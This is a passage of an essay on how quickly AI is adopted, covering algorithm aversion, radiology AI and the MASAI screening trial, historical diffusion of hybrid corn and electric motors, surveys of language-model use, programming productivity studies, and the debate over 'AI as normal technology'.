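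Whether people prefer a machine also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting sales. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that both conditions are necessary. This fits the earlier experiments fairly well, since watching a model make mistakes makes it look less capable. But coders rated each task after the studies were done, so the ratings may differ from what the participants believed.

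*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a review of 440 results from two decades of consumer research, found that the average dislike of AI is small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person rates an AI service and another rates the same service from a human, the AI gets the lower rating about 56% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. The review also found that the dislike is changing quickly and often depends on how researchers measure it. A general distrust of machines is too weak to explain why a whole profession ignores an accurate one. A better candidate explanation is the reluctance of people whose own judgement is at stake, and radiologists are a good test of it.

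### Hinton's forecast for radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten, which would be November 2026.

The profession has grown since then. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before, Deena Mousa reported that year in *Works in Progress*. Radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so the real increase was about 9%. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to the New York Times.

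Workloads have grown too. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists found that demand for CT and MRI scans rose by 8% in 2024 while the number of radiologists rose by 4.7%. It estimated that the country had 29% fewer specialists than it needed.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his forecast about capability, because software does match radiologists on some narrow tasks. But it doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because that decision depends on how many of them hospitals will need. Hospitals that had followed the advice would now have an even worse shortage.

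By July 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed about 1,250 medical devices that use AI, and roughly three-quarters were for radiology. Most reached the market through a process that requires makers to show that a device is similar to an existing one, but doesn't require proof that patients benefit.

Radiologists' use of AI is rising but remains well behind the number of AI products. In a 2024 survey of 572 members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018. People interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, and anyone with a single tool counted as a user. In England, the National Health Service paid for chest-imaging AI in 66 hospital trusts. Researchers at University College London found that 23 were still not using it in June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete.

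### Why radiologists still read most scans

Most of the tools perform only one task. Mousa estimates that about 60% of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a small share of scans. A program that finds lung nodules on a chest scan doesn't check the heart, bones or liver, so the hospital pays for the program and still needs the radiologist. General-purpose models may remove this obstacle. On a set of 50 difficult cases called Radiology's Last Exam, GPT-5 got 30% right in September 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro got 51% two months later. Trainees got 45% and qualified radiologists got 83%.

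Accuracy can also fall when a program moves to a new hospital. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. It ranked a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was far more common in one of the first two systems (34% of X-rays) than in the other (1%), and the network could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. Ranking the first two systems' X-rays by hospital system alone would have scored 86%. A buyer therefore has to test a program on its own patients, which costs money and takes staff time.

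Liability discourages hospitals from removing the radiologist, and may make the software unattractive even as an assistant. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI program had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the program had missed it too. A radiologist who correctly overrules a false alarm gets no credit for it in court, because nobody sues. The cost rule also favours keeping the radiologist, because a missed bleed costs so much more than the fee for reading a scan that a second reader is usually worth paying for.

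Payment rules can influence whether a tool is adopted, regardless of how useful it is. American insurers mostly pay for a radiologist's reading and have few billing codes for AI, so a hospital often has to cover the software's cost from savings elsewhere. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, did begin paying extra for an older technology, computer-aided detection in mammograms (breast X-rays), in the early 2000s. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Constance Lehman and colleagues later compared 271 radiologists' readings with and without the software. The radiologists found 85% of cancers with it and 87% without it, so it had brought no benefit.

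Radiologists also do much besides reading images. A Canadian study of three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. If software halved the reading time, it would free 18% of a radiologist's day. With demand rising by 8% a year, the freed time would be used up in less than three years.

Algorithm aversion also contributes, though it is hard to say how much. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays to assess, with and without an AI program's predictions. The program was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. They gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence although both were based on the same X-ray.

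Other radiologists have made the opposite mistake of trusting a program too much. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced readers classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the program's suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. Both mistakes make a program's advice less useful to doctors. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it is usually better to give a case either to the machine or to a person than to have a person use the machine's advice.

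### The MASAI trial

A Swedish trial of breast screening used AI partly in this way, to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every one. The trial, called MASAI and led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. The program scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

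In 2025 the researchers published the numbers of cancers found and readings made. The main result, the number of interval cancers, which women discover between screenings, followed in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
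| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They probably saved less than 44% of their time, because the mammograms that still got two readings were the difficult ones.

Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, so the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, matters more than the number found. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but with numbers this small the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they could. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI screening is about as safe as two radiologists, and weaker evidence that it is safer. Screening found 76 more cancers in the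 AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next round of screening should show how many of the other extra cancers were simply found early.

A German study of about 463,000 women supports the same conclusion. Radiologists who chose to use AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, though the study did not assign the women at random.

In MASAI a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the saving came from dropping the second reading. In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so the same method would save no readings there.

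## How fast adoption runs, from hybrid corn to language models

Most technologies spread through thousands of separate decisions by farmers, factory owners or office workers, whereas a screening programme can switch to AI in a single decision. How fast a technology seems to spread depends on whether one counts its users or the amount of work done with it. It also depends on whether a user means someone who has tried it once, someone who uses it every day, or a firm with one employee who does.

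### Hybrid corn and the logistic curve

The classic study of adoption is about seed. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined how quickly American farmers switched to hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines. It yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than older varieties. In nearly every area the hybrid share of corn acreage rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Griliches summarised each area's rise with a logistic curve:

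*P* = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−(*a* + *bt*))),

where *P* is the share of acreage in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling at which the share levels off, *b* is the speed, and *a* moves the whole curve earlier or later. The share grows by *bP*(*K* − *P*) ÷ *K* a year, so it rises fastest when it is half the ceiling.

For Iowa, with years counted from 1940, *K* is 1, *b* is 1.02 and *a* is about 2.23. The formula gives 5% for 1935 and 90% for 1940, compared with actual shares of 6% and 90%.

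A technology takes 4.39 ÷ *b* years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which was 4.3 years in Iowa. In Georgia *b* was 0.50, so the same rise took 8.8 years, and the ceiling was only 80% of acreage. Georgia reached 90% of its ceiling about 17 years after Iowa did. Slower acceptance by farmers accounted for only 4.5 of those years. The other 12 came from a later start, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each region and produced few good southern ones before the mid-1940s.

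Farmers also adopted hybrids gradually on their own land. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, shows that when Iowa farmers first tried hybrid seed, they planted only a small part of their corn with it, and almost none planted all of it. The share of farmers who had tried hybrids was therefore well above the share of corn acreage planted with them.

The logistic curve is much better at describing a finished rise than at predicting one still under way. Griliches chose each ceiling by trying values until the data formed a straight line on special graph paper, which he could do only because most of the rise had already happened. Suppose two technologies both start at 1% with *b* = 1, but one has a ceiling of 100% and the other a ceiling of 20%. After two years they are at 6.9% and 5.6%, a gap that a survey could easily miss. After six years they are at 80% and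 19%.

### Lags between countries

Countries differ even more than states. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), gives an average of 47 years and a median of 35.

These lags end when a country began using a technology, not when most people had it. Comin and Hobijn inferred the starting dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, since use that is still climbing steeply suggests a recent start. For steam and motor ships, the method gives 1813 for the United States, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, and 1959 for Nigeria. They left out almost a third of the cases because the method gave implausible dates, such as adoption long before the invention.

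The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The data exaggerate this trend somewhat because they end in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 can't show a lag of more than 20 years, and countries that still lacked it in 2003 are left out of the average. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend among inventions from before 1950, where the cut-off matters much less.

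Adoption also depends on how much people use a technology after it arrives. *How do new technologies diffuse*, which extends the method to 31 technologies, puts the average lag at 41 years and finds that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. According to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), the gap between countries in arrival dates has narrowed while the gap in intensity has widened. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic curve stops fitting once intensity of use is included. The arrival lag has almost disappeared for language models, because people in most countries could open ChatGPT in a browser within months of its release, so how much they use it is now more informative than when it arrived.

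### Electric motors in factories

Factories took decades to switch to electric motors, even after they had access to them. According to Devine (1983), steam engines still supplied about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1900. Electric motors supplied about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the slow electrification of factories to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from long overhead shafts and belts. David and Wright (2003) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that owners at first used electric motors to turn sections of the same shafts, because it didn't pay to scrap buildings and equipment that still worked. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then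 be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one department could stop without shutting down the rest.

Output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute the acceleration partly to electricity and partly to a sharp rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended, which also pushed firms to reorganise.

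The comparison with computers was also a forecast, and a fairly good one, since American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes "technological presbyopia", a long-sightedness in which enthusiasts see a technology's distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. This would lead them to overestimate the technology's short-run effects, as in the first half of Amara's saying.

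### How many people and firms use language models

Language models spread while making mistakes that employers would not accept from a competent clerk. Almost three years after ChatGPT came out, GPT-5's work was good enough on 39% of office tasks in OpenAI's own test.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about generative AI since 2024. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they report that nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 64 used it in late 2024. Among workers, 23% had used it for their jobs in the previous week and 9% used it every working day. Adoption looks much lower when measured by time, because generative AI assisted with only 1 to 5% of all working hours.

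Bick, Blandin and Deming compared the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, counting from the IBM PC in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. After about three years, 55% of adults under 65 used generative AI, compared with 20% for the PC and 30% for the internet. At work, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC. Much of its lead in overall use is probably due to how little it cost to try, since an IBM PC cost more than $1,500, whereas ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned.

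Counts of firms vary even more. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. It used to ask whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share saying yes rose from under 4% in September 2023 to about 10% in the autumn of 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounts, and the share jumped to about 18%. If the two series were joined, this jump would look like a boom in adoption, though it came mostly from the change of wording. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026.

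In McKinsey's 2025 survey, by contrast, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one function. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and most firms are tiny, while McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large companies. If ten firms with 500 workers each use AI and ninety firms with five workers each don't, only 10% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 92% of the workers.

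The logistic formula allows a rough comparison of adoption speeds. The figures below for AI and motors assume a ceiling of 100%, though nobody can know yet whether that is right for AI.

| Technology | What is counted | *b* | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | Corn acreage | 1.02 | 4.3 |
| Hybrid corn, Georgia | Corn acreage | 0.50 | 8.8 |
| Generative AI, United States, November 2024 to August 2025 | Working hours | 0.46 | About 10 |
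| AI, American firms, eight months to mid-2026 | Firms with any use | 0.38 | About 12 |
| Electric motors, American factories, 1919 to 1929 | Power capacity | 0.14 | Just over 30 |

The working-hours row uses Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimates of 4.1% and 5.7%. Each AI row is based on two estimates less than a year apart, and rounding alone could put the 12-year figure for firms anywhere from 9 to 16 years. Even so, AI seems to be spreading through American work faster than motors spread through factories, and much more slowly than the figures for people who have tried it suggest.

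Adoption isn't always a sign that users find a tool worthwhile. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't take up the tools (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*).

### What the use has yielded

Programming provides the best evidence, because it leaves detailed records and programmers took up AI early. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and change). The developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and still believed afterwards that it had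 reduced it by 20%.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from about 2 to 39%. Its more lasting lesson is that self-reports of time saved can be wrong, because METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The same caution applies to Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey of August 2025, in which workers thought AI saved them 1.6% of all working hours, or about 17 minutes for every hour they used it.

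METR began a larger study in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (margin of error: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (margin of error: 15% less to 9% more). METR considered these results unreliable because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who took part held back tasks for the same reason. The study therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, so the real gain was likely larger.

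A study by He and colleagues followed a software company for longer, analysing 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured by merged, or accepted, pull requests. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools.

The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, so the company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the order came. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues put the gain at 46% rather than 100%. Even that may be too high, since two stricter methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable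 from zero. But those methods treat the steep company-wide rise of early 2026 as unrelated to AI, which probably caused some of it.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. But human reviewers could not keep up. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Programs took over much of the reviewing, and nobody yet knows what they missed, since hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble.

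Starting to use AI also raised output much more in newer code, by 44% in collections of code the company had created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The newer code also used more modern tools, so age may not be the whole reason. Still, the smaller gain in older code resembles what happened in factories that added motors to their old shafts. It may also help explain METR's first result, since the developers in that study were working on large, long-established projects.

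Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. This could happen if, for example, writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while testing, design and decisions take as long as before. Each release would then need 0.36 ÷ 2.8 + 0.64 = 0.77 of the original time, which allows 30% more releases. Even instantaneous coding would raise the gain only to 56%.

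Companies report a similar gap. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, and competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers before they show up as profit. Still, that share would probably have risen if agents were already transforming large firms.

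### Three reversals

Some companies have gone back on their use of AI, for quite different reasons.

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. By Klarna's count, that was the work of 700 full-time agents, and the assistant settled a query in under 2 minutes instead of 11. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Its measures of speed and volume had not captured how well the assistant handled difficult cases. But it kept the assistant, which by November 2025 was doing the work of 853 agents. News reports of a retreat from AI were misleading about the assistant's share of the work, which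 had grown.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to its reply, he could claim the discount after buying his ticket. A page linked in the reply gave the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued, in the tribunal's summary, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded C$650.88 in damages. Nobody had made sure that the chatbot's answers matched the policy, and the airline had expected customers to check them. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but if they follow it, firms can't leave their customers to pay for a chatbot's errors. Moffatt used the chatbot before ChatGPT's release, so it was probably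 an older kind of program.

In July 2024 McDonald's ended its test of IBM's automated drive-through ordering system in more than 100 American restaurants. Its chief executive had said in 2021 that the system got about 85% of orders right and needed human help with about a fifth of orders. At 85% accuracy, a drive-through serving 60 cars an hour would get nine orders wrong every hour. CNBC reported that the software had trouble with accents and dialects. Savings were limited because someone had to stay ready to take over, and a mistake held up the whole queue. McDonald's said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future.

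Only Klarna's system is known to have been built on a modern language model. The other two cases are therefore weak evidence about what such models can do, but better evidence about how companies misjudge the consequences of errors.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption. They argue that methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on how fast people learn, organisations rearrange their work and institutions change their rules, so they expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They compare AI with electricity, and use "normal" to mean that it will stay under human control and spread like earlier important technologies, not that its effects will be small.

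Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest spread where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program the medical-records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. Developers find such faults only through real use, which takes time, as it did with driverless cars. Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the comparison with the personal computer, because it leaves out both the price of a PC and how little most people use generative AI.

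*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and other members of the *AI 2027* team, replies that individuals don't wait for institutions, pointing out that doctors and lawyers began consulting chatbots on their own initiative. The survey figures support this. But private use mostly speeds up tasks within an existing job, and the gap between coding and releases suggests that this may change the final output little.

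In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a different reason to expect fast adoption. People had to redesign factories around motors, but a sufficiently capable AI agent could join a company like a new remote employee and learn its systems, with little reorganisation. Adoption might then be slow until agents reach that level, and sudden afterwards. The 2026 evidence doesn't show this yet. An agent that adapted like a good employee should have helped almost as much in the software company's old code as in its new code, and the AI tools didn't. If Aschenbrenner is right, however, the slow adoption of weaker systems is little guide to how fast more capable ones will be adopted.

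The most serious challenge is that AI's largest effects may not depend on wide adoption. In *AI 2027*, a few companies use AI to speed up their own research, and the rest of the economy hardly matters until later. These companies write their own rules and employ people who are eager to use the tools. Even the ordinary software company that He and colleagues studied went from almost no AI-written pull requests in early 2025 to about 90% by April 2026, far faster than a timescale of decades. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that writing code was the easy part, and that reviewing it soon became the bottleneck. The company's response doesn't clearly support either side. It let programs do more of the reviewing instead of slowing down so its reviewers could catch up.

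"Decades" is also hard to test, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't say what rate of adoption would prove them wrong. Working hours would be a better measure than users or firms. If the share of American working hours that involve generative AI followed the curve in the table, it would reach about a third in 2030 and half in late 2031, nine years after ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects 18% by 2030. Electric motors took about 35 years from their first use in factories to supply half of factory power.
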